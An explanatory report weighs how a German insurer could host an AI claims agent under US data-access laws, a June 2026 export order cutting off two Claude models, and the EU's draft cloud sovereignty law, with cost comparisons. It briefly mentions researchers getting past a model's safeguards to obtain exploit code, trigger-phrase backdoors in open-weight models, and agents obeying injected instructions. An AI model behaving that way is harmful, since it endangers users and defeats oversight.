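In 2013 American investigators got a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. The US Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* took the dispute to the Supreme Court, but Congress changed the law before the court ruled. Its *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

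An American court's reach therefore depends on whether an American company controls the data, not on where the data is stored. Anthropic's standard service stores the insurer's session log in the United States, so an American court can order its disclosure. If the insurer uses Claude through Amazon's Frankfurt region, a court can also demand whatever Amazon stores there, as long as the American company can retrieve it. The Act covers communication services and "remote computing services", which American law defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public, a definition that very probably includes hosted agents.

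The Act does not let officials browse through a provider's servers. According to the US Department of Justice, it gave investigators no new authority to acquire data and did not change which companies fall under American jurisdiction. To get the content of messages, investigators normally need a warrant, and a judge must find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. Investigators looking into a fraud ring could get a warrant for certain claims, but not one based on general curiosity about German patients. Zero data retention also helps in practice, because a provider can't disclose data it no longer has.

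A provider can ask the court to cancel or change a demand. The CLOUD Act gives it 14 days to do so if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure might break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a government needs a special agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have one, but the EU does not, and DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that events in 2026 froze the negotiations. The German insurer's provider would therefore have to rely on comity, an older principle under which American courts take other countries' laws into account. The Act still allows this, as Inside Privacy explains, but the outcome is harder to predict. The insurer might not know about the case, because a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer.

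Other governments claim similar powers. In 2025 a Canadian court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to hand over data stored in France, Britain and Australia. The EU's own rules on electronic evidence, which took effect in August 2026, let European authorities demand data from companies that offer services in the EU, wherever the companies store it.

### How intelligence collection differs

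Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the US Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States, for up to a year at a time, to collect foreign-intelligence information. The surveillance doesn't have to relate to a crime. A special court reviews the categories of information and the procedures for choosing targets, but no judge approves individual targets. The Director's office counted about 292,000 targets in 2024.

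Providers must help and usually must keep their help secret. If a policyholder of the invented insurer were a diplomat, American agencies could be interested in that person's messages, and possibly in their health, without suspecting them of anything. Section 702 can also cover communications as they pass through a provider, so deleting them afterwards protects less than it does against a warrant for stored data. Congress grants the power for a few years at a time and sometimes changes it on renewal. In 2024 it extended the duty to help to more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

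### European rules against disclosure

Two European laws limit foreign governments' access to data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data can have legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. The usual example is a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets American investigators, for instance, ask the German authorities to obtain evidence for them. The GDPR's other grounds for transferring data abroad still apply.

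Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. This would include the insurer's statistics on the average price of physiotherapy, but not a named patient's bill, which falls under the GDPR. Providers must take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from getting such non-personal data in breach of EU or national law. If no treaty covers a foreign order, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, such as requiring the order to be specific and allowing a court to review the provider's objections. The provider must also inform the customer before handing over the data, unless the request serves law enforcement and needs secrecy to be effective.

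Neither article binds an American judge. A provider that does business in both the United States and Europe may have to choose between disobeying an American court and risking a European fine. European law gives it a good argument against the order and a reason to design its service so that it can't read the data.

### How often do providers hand over data?

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate committee questioned Microsoft France about public contracts. The senators asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. He could not, but said that such a disclosure had never happened. He also said that Microsoft challenges badly founded requests and tries to refer investigators to the customer.

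Published figures suggest that disclosures are rare, at least in criminal cases. AWS says that since it began counting in 2020, no request has led it to give the US government business or public-sector customers' content stored outside the United States. This is the company's own count, and few customers ran agents during that period. Agents' logs may interest investigators more than most stored files because the logs combine material from many systems.

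Much less is known about intelligence requests, because American law allows companies to publish only broad ranges, such as 0 to 499 orders in six months. These ranges don't show whether any of the people affected were customers of a German insurer. A company can report what it has disclosed, within those limits, but it can't promise to disobey a valid order, so Carniaux could not honestly have given a different answer.

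### What encryption can protect

If the insurer encrypts old claims before uploading them and keeps the key on its own premises, the provider holds only unreadable text, so even full compliance with a warrant reveals no diagnoses. The CLOUD Act also bars agreements with foreign governments from requiring providers to be able to decrypt data.

However, the protection depends on where the key is kept. Many cloud services offer "customer-managed" keys, which the provider stores and uses on the customer's instructions. The customer can withdraw access, but until then the provider's systems can decrypt the data, and a court might order the provider to do so. The insurer gets stronger protection by keeping the key on its own hardware.

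Even that key doesn't protect a claim while the agent is working on it. The model can't calculate an 80 percent reimbursement from encrypted text, so something has to decrypt the bill first. Methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for large language models. Withdrawing the key later doesn't undo what the provider's systems have already processed.

Confidential computing, which protects data in hardware, narrows this gap. The insurer could set its key server to release a key only after the hardware has proved which software is running. If an American court ordered the provider to install a version that copied diagnoses, the proof would change and the key server would not release the key.

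The approved software could still expose the data if it wrote diagnoses to an ordinary log, so the insurer would need this protection for the loop and the session log as well as the model. The hardware also has weaknesses. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, extracted secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a thief would struggle to get but a provider acting under a government order already has.

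### June 2026: nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export control rules to cut European customers off from two Anthropic models, and encryption could not have prevented it. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Fable was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, late on Friday evening in Europe. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

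The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The US government did not publish the order, so its wording is known mainly from Anthropic. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government issued the order because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

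Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls four days later, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had only a promise that it would return as quickly as possible. Fable 5 also came back with a new filter that stopped more harmless programming requests than before and passed them to Opus 4.8, so an agent that had worked well on 11 June might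 have behaved differently in July.

### Were European customers treated differently?

The order discriminated by nationality, but the shutdown initially affected all customers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, correctly wrote that Anthropic had to cut off all users outside the United States. However, American customers lost the models at the same moment and were in the same position as European customers for two weeks.

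The first institutions to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that foreign governments and companies were still waiting to learn when they would be next. Britain had asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Fable 5, by contrast, came back for Europeans and Americans on the same day.

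ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was negotiating access to Mythos when the export order arrived. By September it was testing Mythos 5 but didn't have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The order can't explain the whole delay, because Anthropic and the EU had also spent months discussing the terms. The difference in treatment was small for an ordinary business like the insurer, which would use Fable, but considerable for European agencies that defend public networks.

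### How Europe responded

The European Commission avoided a direct confrontation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged the security concerns, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and called for more technological sovereignty. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron explored whether "trusted partners" could get access at the G7 summit on 17 June. EU officials also held talks with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access by itself.

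National politicians were blunter. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI is infrastructure "that others can unplug" when Europe doesn't control its models and computing power. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collects similar reactions from British, Dutch and French politicians of different parties, several of whom wanted more money for domestic models.

Researchers disagreed about that remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Fable 5 and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade-policy threats. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers in June but was not allowed to,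 so a contract with the company alone would not have helped, and Röttger's proposal depends on the threats restraining Washington.

Large companies mostly talked about spreading the risk. In *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Marchandon that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Cedrik Neike of Siemens warned against confusing sovereignty with self-sufficiency. Orange compared running a Chinese model on European servers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, because the model then sends no data abroad.

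Using a mix of suppliers protects a company only if they don't all depend on the same government. In the same month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An insurer with Claude as its main model and GPT-5.6 as its reserve would have been unable to use the newest version of either, though it could still have used older models from both companies.

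Many businesses may accept the risk. In a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, 43 percent of respondents said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, who says most executives still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. Warner says that before June "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States could cut off access.

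### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. American companies may not provide services to people on the sanctions list. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Many commentators concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft denied this, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as an institution. It confirmed that Khan had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process. It is unclear from this account who disconnected him. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product.

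The sanctions did not apply to Microsoft's other customers in The Hague, and a health insurer is an unlikely target for similar sanctions. But sanctions can also affect an organisation through a single person, such as a board member or a large shareholder, and a provider that is unsure what the rules require may cut off more than it has to.

### Why a stopped agent can be worse than locked files

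If the insurer loses access to stored files, it can restore a backup and open the files with other software. A hosted agent is harder to replace, because the provider may hold the model, the loop, the session log, the saved notes and the credentials. These can all become unavailable at once, leaving claims half finished.

The June order was a mild case because it removed two models but left Anthropic's service running. The insurer could have switched its agent to Opus 4.8, but would have had to test the change. The table shows what would remain in that case and what would remain if the provider had to end the service altogether.

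| Where the agent runs | If the provider withdraws one model | If the provider ends the whole service |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at Anthropic | The insurer switches to another Claude model; log and notes remain | Model, loop, log, notes and stored credentials are unavailable |
| Self-hosted sandbox | The same | The insurer keeps its files and tools, but not the loop or log |
| Managed Agents on the insurer's servers | The same | The insurer keeps the log and notes, but has no model that fits the loop |
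| Open-weight model on the insurer's servers | The downloaded copy keeps working | The agent keeps working, without updates |

Suppose the order had covered every Claude model and the insurer had no substitute. Its agent would have been unavailable for the 12 working days from 15 to 30 June, which at 400 claims a day means 4,800 claims. If each claim took a handler 15 minutes longer without the agent, the insurer would have needed 1,200 extra hours of work, or 12 to 13 people working full-time over those days. If the agent had been doing the job for two years, the insurer might no longer employ those people.

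When a session stops between two steps, someone also has to find out whether the agent changed a record or sent a request to a clinic. The best source is the session log, which may be on the servers the insurer can't reach. Regular exports of the log would solve this part of the problem at little cost.

### How likely is a cut-off?

Such events will probably remain rare. Bloomberg called the June order unprecedented, and the government withdrew it after 18 days. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries had called for its removal, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The order also hurt American customers and an American company. Providers have a strong commercial reason to keep serving Europe. Anthropic reportedly has over 300,000 business customers, and says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa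 grew more than ninefold in a year.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to include this promise in its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. A private insurer would have to negotiate a similar clause.

But a provider can resist a demand for data more easily than an order to stop service. When a provider uses the CLOUD Act's procedure to challenge a warrant, it normally doesn't have to hand anything over until the court decides. The export order applied immediately, and Anthropic complied the same evening, even though it publicly disagreed with the order and called it a misunderstanding. A lawsuit would have done little for customers unless it had been resolved within the 19 days they were without the models.

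A cut-off can also happen without a quarrel with Europe. Birchall suggests that the order may have had more to do with the Trump administration's relations with Anthropic than with foreign users. If so, European customers can't judge the risk from transatlantic relations alone. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. One case doesn't establish a trend, but the US government's request to OpenAI in the same month makes the concern more plausible.

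If the insurer expected an outage like the one in the example once every ten years, its staff would have an average of 120 extra hours of work a year. That alone would hardly justify choosing a much weaker model. But all 1,200 hours would fall within three weeks, while policyholders waited for their money and legal deadlines continued to run. EU rules on digital resilience in finance already require private insurers to have an exit plan for outside IT services that support critical functions. The insurer could test its plan by switching the agent off for a day and seeing how many claims its staff can still decide.

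## Which hosting options does Europe's sovereignty policy favour, and what does each cost?

A company can practise for a cut-off on its own, but it also needs another provider to switch to, and most providers of the strongest models are American. The EU's main answer is the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law on public purchasing that the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American export order. According to the draft, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stagnated since. Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 percent of the market.

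The proposal would bind EU institutions and public authorities when they buy cloud services for their own use. The invented insurer is private, so the purchasing rules would not apply to it. A German statutory health fund would have to follow them, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that these funds are public buyers.

The proposal defines AI agents mainly to fund research, including a European platform for running them at scale. Its sovereignty rules apply to "cloud computing services", which EU law defines broadly as remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A hosted service such as Managed Agents very probably qualifies. A health fund that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines isn't buying a cloud service, so the rules would not cover that choice.

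### What the four levels demand

The proposal sorts cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). A service at level 3 or 4 must also meet the criteria for the lower levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the service | The provider | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |
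| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the public body requires otherwise | Same | Same | Sensitive data in the EU without exception |
| Staff | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Foreign software | No general restriction | Audits of security-relevant parts and a plan for replacing them | Same | No foreign control over its development |
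| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |

Most of the argument is about Level 2. A provider with an American parent can qualify if it shows that the parent cannot restrict the service, disrupt it or access customers' data. The parent must also be unable to make the provider apply foreign sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts them. These conditions should prevent another case like that of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor.

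Level 3 bans foreign control, but the Commission could approve foreign countries whose companies may still apply. An approved country must have an adequacy decision under the GDPR, a market open to European cloud companies, and no measures that could compel a provider to interrupt its service. On that wording, the United States would struggle to qualify after the export order of June 2026.

Foreign-controlled providers also have to guarantee that their home country doesn't require them to report software vulnerabilities to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so Chinese cloud companies would probably fail even level 1.

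### Who decides which level applies

Level 1 would be the minimum for every public body. Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, each member state would assess which public activities help to preserve "public order" and need level 2, 3 or 4. The assessment would cover security, defence and justice, and sectors such as energy, transport and health. Member states would have to consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign government read it or the service stopped. The Commission would set the method and could overrule the result. A public body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to switch.

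Germany would therefore have to decide whether paying health claims contributes to public order. A leak of diagnoses from funds that insure more than 70 million people might threaten public order, though a week without physiotherapy refunds probably wouldn't.

Public buyers could make an exception if no recognised service met their need, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. They may need these exceptions at first, because the official list of recognised services might be nearly empty when the rules start to apply. That would happen a year after entry into force, which is also the deadline for countries to name the authorities that recognise services. Recognition could then take 60 days for the first assessment and another 60 for other countries to review it. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, predicts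 that some authorities will put off moving to the cloud while the levels remain uncertain.

Private companies in critical sectors may carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory. The listed sectors include banks and hospitals but not insurers. The Commission expects regulated companies to copy public buyers' requirements, so a private insurer may still encounter the four levels in its suppliers' brochures and its auditors' questions.

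### A small bonus for European technology

Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would also have to award points for "Union added value", such as using software developed or hardware made in the EU. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5 percent.

Suppose an American bidder gets 3 of the 15 bonus points for added value and 95 of the other 105 points, for a total of 98. A European bidder with all 15 bonus points and 84 of the other points would win with 99. The bonus would then have decided the contract, although the proposal requires it to be "ancillary and not decisive". Buyers would need guidance on how to reconcile the scoring with that requirement.

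An American company that does its research in Munich could earn some of the points, because ownership doesn't determine the score. According to Inside Global Tech, the rule may encourage global companies to invest more in Europe.

### Where the proposal stands

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. On 11 November 2026, Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported that Parliament had presented a report on the proposal. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress, so the levels and their criteria can change. If the two institutions adopted the law in the summer of 2027, most of it would apply from the summer of 2028.

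The cost is also in dispute. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality control body, gave a negative second opinion in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The board later let the proposal proceed, but asked the Commission to include the cost of switching providers in its summary of costs and benefits. For a hosted agent, that cost includes rebuilding the loop, reconnecting the tools and testing the new model.

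### Too strict or too weak?

American technology companies object that the proposal discriminates. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the position of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google. "Discriminatory" is a fair description of levels 3 and 4, which exclude companies because of who controls them. The Commission defends this exclusion with the public-order exception in the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. It also argues that most public services would not need the highest levels.

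The charge of fragmentation is harder to judge. Several countries already have their own rules for trusted clouds, and a single recognition valid throughout the EU would replace some of these. But 27 governments could still assign different levels to the same activity. A provider might sell its agent to health funds in one country and find that a neighbouring country requires level 3 for the same use.

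Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, published by the think tank Open Future, make the opposite criticism. They argue that the law would more likely preserve the status quo, because about 70 percent of public activities would stay at level 1, where foreign control doesn't matter, and level 2 would leave room for American companies' sovereign clouds. They also fear that the levels would become a ceiling, so that a public body whose work doesn't concern public order might find it hard to demand a European-controlled service.

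Warso and Irion also find a gap in the rules on training AI. Levels 2 to 4 prevent foreign-operated AI systems from learning from data "generated by using" the service. An agent's session log clearly fits that description, but a scanned claim that the customer uploads may not. They want to ban all training on customers' data unless the public body explicitly agrees.

The two objections partly cancel out. If American companies keep 70 percent of public activities and compete for some of the rest, the law doesn't shut them out. But even level 1 would require public bodies to move some hosted agents to servers in Europe. Anthropic's standard hosted agent stores its sessions in the United States, and OpenAI, which offers European storage for some other products, doesn't commit to it for its Agents API. Public bodies could still buy agents hosted in Europe from American companies.

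European telecom companies mostly like the proposal. Connect Europe (2026), their association, welcomes common sovereignty criteria but wants them to be "ambitious but proportionate". Some of its members also have a stake in US cloud technology. Orange, for example, co-owns a company that sells Microsoft's cloud technology in France.

### Testing the options

The table shows the highest level each option could plausibly reach under the June draft. These levels are interpretations of the draft, which no auditor has yet applied.

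| Option | Highest plausible level | Choice of models | Work for the customer | Who watches for misuse | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard hosted agent | None | Claude | Least | Anthropic, or the customer under its newer safeguards | Replacing the model, loop and log |
| American provider's European region | 1 | Claude and others | Running the loop | Cloud provider and customer | Replacing the model, and the hosting if the loop runs there |
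| American provider's sovereign cloud | 2 | Whatever the provider installs there | Running the loop | Provider's European staff and customer | The same |
| American model at a European-controlled operator | 3 | Few so far | Depends on the service | Operator and customer | Changing operator or model |
| European provider such as Mistral | 3 | That provider's models | Depends on the service | Provider and customer | Easier if the model's weights are public |
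| Open-weight model at a European cloud | 3 | Any open-weight model the cloud offers | Running the loop | Mostly the customer | Moving the same model elsewhere |
| Open-weight model on the customer's servers | Rules don't apply | Any open-weight model that fits | Most | Only the customer | Little, since the customer has everything |

One option is to use **an American provider's European region**. Claude on Amazon Bedrock could probably meet level 1, because Amazon sells its cloud services in Europe through a company in Luxembourg. But Bedrock's "EU" endpoint can send requests to London or Zurich, which are outside the EU, so a health fund would need stricter routing.

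The proposal's data rule also covers metadata and telemetry, which complicates monitoring for misuse. If a safety system in Frankfurt sends an American team an alert with only a category and a severity, the alert may count as data leaving the EU. To offer such monitoring to public bodies, a provider might need a European team to receive the alerts, or explicit permission from each customer.

**An American provider's sovereign cloud.** Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. German companies run it separately from Amazon's other regions, with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says these employees have access to a copy of the source code, so they can keep the service running if its connection to the rest of the world fails. Microsoft announced a range of sovereign products in June 2025. In its European data centres, staff living in Europe supervise remote access,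 and customers can keep their encryption keys on their own hardware. A separate version runs in the customer's own data centre.

Both companies would aim for level 2 but remain American-owned. An auditor would have to decide whether local managers and technical barriers really prevent the parent company from accessing the data under an American court order. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, although the fee must not depend on the result. The proposal is also inconsistent, because the Commission writes in the introduction that providers' tailored versions "do not address the core sovereignty issues" but then sets criteria for level 2 that such versions might meet.

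A sovereign cloud that operates separately gets a new model only when somebody installs it there, so the insurer would have to check that the model it wants is available.

**An American model run by a European-controlled operator.** Several European companies run American cloud technology under their own control. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's technology in France, and S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, runs Google's. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced that they planned to launch a service for Germany's public sector in 2026. It would run on the cloud of Delos, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's technology. Customers who host Managed Agents themselves can't get Claude from this kind of operator.

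Such an operator could reach level 3, where the provider must be free of foreign control but may use foreign software. It would need a plan for replacing that software if a foreign country "imposes restrictions", which is almost exactly what happened in June 2026. A European operator with a copy of an American model might still have to stop using it, since export controls can apply to the technology wherever it is.

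**A European provider.** Mistral is French and could aim for level 3, but auditors would examine its shareholders, board seats, vetoes and financial links for signs of foreign control. The Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025. American venture capital firms also own stakes, which matter only if they bring decisive influence.

Subcontractors may be a greater obstacle, because level 3 also requires those with access to sensitive information to be free of foreign control. In 2025, Mistral's terms let some subcontractors process data outside the EU. The rule also affects German software companies that sell an agent under their own brand but send every request to an American model. The model supplier would count as a subcontractor because it has access to the diagnoses, so the agent would fail level 3.

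A European cloud company can run an **open-weight model** for its customers. IONOS in Germany and OVHcloud and Scaleway in France sell this service, so customers don't need their own graphics processors. A customer that also keeps a copy of the weights can move the same model to another cloud.

Level 4 may be too strict for almost anyone to meet. The proposal excludes hardware from the assessment, so a European cloud could use American chips made by Nvidia. But those chips need Nvidia's software, and at level 4 no foreign company may control the development of the software a service uses. If auditors applied this rule literally, hardly any large model running in Europe today would pass. Lawmakers would have to exempt such software or accept that only services without large models can meet level 4.

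### The strongest open-weight models are Chinese

A European organisation that wants to depend less on the United States can use open-weight models, but the best of these come from China. They are some months behind the strongest American models, which are available only as a service. Mistral and OpenAI have also published open-weight models, but customers who choose them for political reasons may get weaker results.

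A Chinese model on a European server sends nothing to China by itself. China can't switch off a downloaded copy, but it could stop its companies from publishing new models, and the European copy would then slowly become outdated. A hidden fault is harder to rule out, because researchers have trained models that behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and nobody can reliably find such a trigger by inspecting the weights.

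Models also vary in their resistance to prompt injection. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents using even the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. The agency has an interest in promoting American AI, and newer models have since replaced those it tested. But an insurer that accepts documents from strangers should run a similar test with its own forged clinic letters, whichever country the model comes from.

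It is unclear how the proposal would treat a Chinese model. The rule on reporting vulnerabilities concerns whoever controls the cloud provider, so a German cloud could run a Chinese model at level 1. Levels 2 and 3 require source code audits for security-relevant foreign software, and EU law defines software as "computer code". The model's origin would therefore matter only if its weights, which are billions of numbers, count as software. Auditors would then have to examine the weights, which they can't read like a program.

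### What each option might cost

Anthropic's sample session record works out to about $0.33 a minute. At that rate, a claim that takes two minutes to handle costs about $0.66, and handling the insurer's 100,000 claims a year costs about $66,000. Processing in Europe adds 10 percent. The rest of this example uses invented but plausible figures and treats a dollar as a euro.

- An engineer costs €100,000 a year. Anthropic's standard service takes up a quarter of one engineer's time, running the loop takes one engineer, and running the insurer's own model servers takes another.
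- A European cloud charges a third as much for an open-weight model as Anthropic charges for Claude.
- The insurer's own hardware consists of two servers at €300,000 each, which last four years and use €20,000 of electricity a year.
- In a trial with 500 old claims, handlers have to correct 4 percent of Claude's drafts and 10 percent of the open-weight model's. Each correction takes 15 minutes, and an hour of a handler's time costs €50.
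- An outage like the one described earlier, with 1,200 extra hours of work, happens once in ten years and affects only Claude.

| Yearly cost | Model and hardware | Engineers | Correcting drafts | Expected outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard hosted agent | €66,000 | €25,000 | €50,000 | €6,000 | €147,000 |
| Claude in Amazon's European regions | €72,000 | €100,000 | €50,000 | €6,000 | €228,000 |
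| Open-weight model at a European cloud | €22,000 | €100,000 | €125,000 | – | €247,000 |
| Open-weight model on the insurer's servers | €170,000 | €200,000 | €125,000 | – | €495,000 |

Owning the hardware causes the largest increase in cost. Two servers cost the same whether they process 400 claims a day or 4,000, and the insurer's agent would leave them idle most of the time. A large statutory fund could spread that cost over millions of claims.

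A sovereign cloud would cost about as much as Amazon's ordinary European regions if it offered the same model at the same price. A 20 percent surcharge on the model would add only about €14,000 a year. For an agent of this size, staff and corrections matter more than the price of the model.

The table leaves out the cost of watching the agent. With an open-weight model, no model company looks for stolen logins or suspicious patterns across sessions, so the insurer has to do this itself or pay someone else to. But if the loop and the tools run on a server the insurer controls, it can use monitoring software such as AgentLoupe, which needs access to the machine.

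### The right to switch provider

The EU's Data Act already gives cloud customers, including private ones, a right to leave. Since 12 September 2025, contracts have had to let them switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all.

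A customer can very probably take a hosted agent's session log and notes when switching providers, because the customer's use of the service produced them. The provider can keep its trade secrets, which would include the model and may include the loop. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as virtual machines, have to help customers reach comparable results at the new provider. The insurer could therefore take a complete record of its claims when it leaves Anthropic and still have no working agent.

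The switching rules also exempt test versions that a provider offers for a limited time. Anthropic could argue that the exemption covers the private beta of self-hosted Managed Agents, so a customer in the beta would be safer with exit terms in its contract.

These rights help a customer that is dissatisfied or has found a better price, but they depend on the provider being able to operate during the notice period. The export order of June 2026 allowed no such period. That night, a second model that the insurer had already tested would have helped it more than any right to switch.

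### Two choices for the insurer

If the insurer's first priority is correct decisions at a reasonable cost, with processing in Europe, it should use Claude in Amazon's European regions and run the loop and the session log itself. Anthropic's standard service would save about €81,000 a year but would store the diagnoses in the United States. The open-weight model at a European cloud would cost €19,000 more than Claude at Amazon and produce 6,000 more faulty drafts. If handlers overlook one in 20 of those, 300 more policyholders a year will get a wrong letter.

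The insurer should keep an open-weight model on a European cloud as a backup and run some old claims through it every month. It could then switch within hours if Claude became unavailable. To limit what an American court could obtain, it should also delete old sessions on schedule and keep the encryption keys for its archive in its own building.

Suppose the insurer's first priority is that no American authority can obtain a diagnosis through its provider or stop the agent. That rules out Claude, however good its drafts are, because all its suppliers are American. It also rules out any sovereign cloud controlled by an American parent company. The insurer should choose an open-weight model at a European-controlled cloud and keep a copy of the weights. Running the model on its own servers would cost another €248,000 a year. This would also keep the data from the cloud company, but European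 authorities could still demand it from the insurer.

The insurer could start with a Mistral model and try a Chinese one if Mistral's made too many mistakes. It would have to hire about one more handler to make the extra corrections and have somebody check more of the finished letters.

The insurer's choice changes with its priorities because each set treats rare events differently. Under the first, an outage once every ten years averages €6,000 a year, and the benefit of better drafts easily outweighs that cost. Under the second, the insurer rules out any option with even a small chance of disclosure or a cut-off, then compares the cost of those that remain.

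The open-weight model could soon become the less expensive option. If its drafts needed correction in 8 percent of cases instead of 10, it would cost slightly less overall than Claude at Amazon. The insurer would then no longer pay extra for independence, though it would still have to decide how many wrong letters it could accept. It should therefore repeat the trial with the 500 old claims whenever either model changes.
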